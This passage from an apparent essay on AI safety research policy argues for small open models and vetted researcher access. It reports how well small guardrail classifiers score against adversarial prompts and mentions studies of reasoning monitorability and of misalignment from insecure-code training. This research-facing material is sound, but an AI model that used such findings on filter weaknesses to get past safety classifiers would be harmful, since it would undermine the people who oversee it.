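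Small models have a clearer role as filters that check another model's inputs and outputs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's ShieldGemma classified 62.4 percent of prompts correctly, compared with 54.7 percent for the 9-billion version. Meta's LlamaGuard also did better at the smaller size, scoring 59.9 percent at 1 billion parameters and 48.4 percent at 8 billion. These scores are poor, but using the larger versions would not have raised them. All ten filters in the study did worse on prompts that were not already public.

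*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes small models as a good fit for work with limited hardware or private data, such as a clinic's patient records. This benefit grows as small models improve, because people can do more of their work locally.

### Which models, and what kind of access

Safety researchers often use old models. Haseeb and Tahir used a Qwen2.5 model from September 2024 for their October 2026 paper, and Rao and colleagues used another from the same family. *Monitorability Is Trainable* and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* relied on a January 2025 model distilled from R1, although the far more capable Qwen3.5-9B was available by then. Slow publication explains some of this, but using an old model also lets researchers compare their results with everyone else's.

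A new small model helps safety research most when its developer trained it in a new way. The models distilled from R1 let researchers study long, visible reasoning in small models, and gpt-oss-20b let them study reasoning about safety policies. Venhoff's comparison with reinforcement learning depended on the Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. A slightly higher score on a science test helps much less. Some problems appear only in more capable models, but a better 9-billion-parameter model would not have helped researchers study misalignment from insecure code, which appeared only in models with more than 200 billion parameters.

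Almost none of these experiments needed a model with dangerous knowledge either. A model trained on data filtered to remove hazardous biology could solve the same mathematics problems and learn the same bad financial advice.

A developer could give access only to researchers it has vetted, instead of publishing a model's weights. Their access need not be limited to exchanging text with the model. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic project, already runs large open models on its own servers and lets researchers read and alter the activations remotely. A company could offer the same for a closed model. Vetted access seems clearly better than publication for studies of how dangerous a model becomes after hostile fine-tuning, because the experiment itself produces a harmful model.

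Relying on vetted access for ordinary interpretability research would exclude many useful people. Haseeb and Tahir work at a university in Lahore, and an American company might be unable to admit them under an order like the one that restricted foreigners' access to Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Rao and colleagues needed nobody's permission to check Turner's findings, but a company that controls access can turn away its critics or end the program before anyone repeats a result. Vetted access is most valuable for frontier models, where outsiders currently have no other way to check whether findings from small models still hold.

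*Position* proposes giving the public small analogs of large models while the large models stay closed. This could make research on small models much more relevant to frontier systems. But a laboratory would probably make its analog by distilling the large model, and if the analog were highly capable, the law would require the kind of release that raises proliferation concerns. The proposal works best if an analog can share the large model's internal workings without most of its dangerous capabilities, and nobody has yet shown how to build such an analog.
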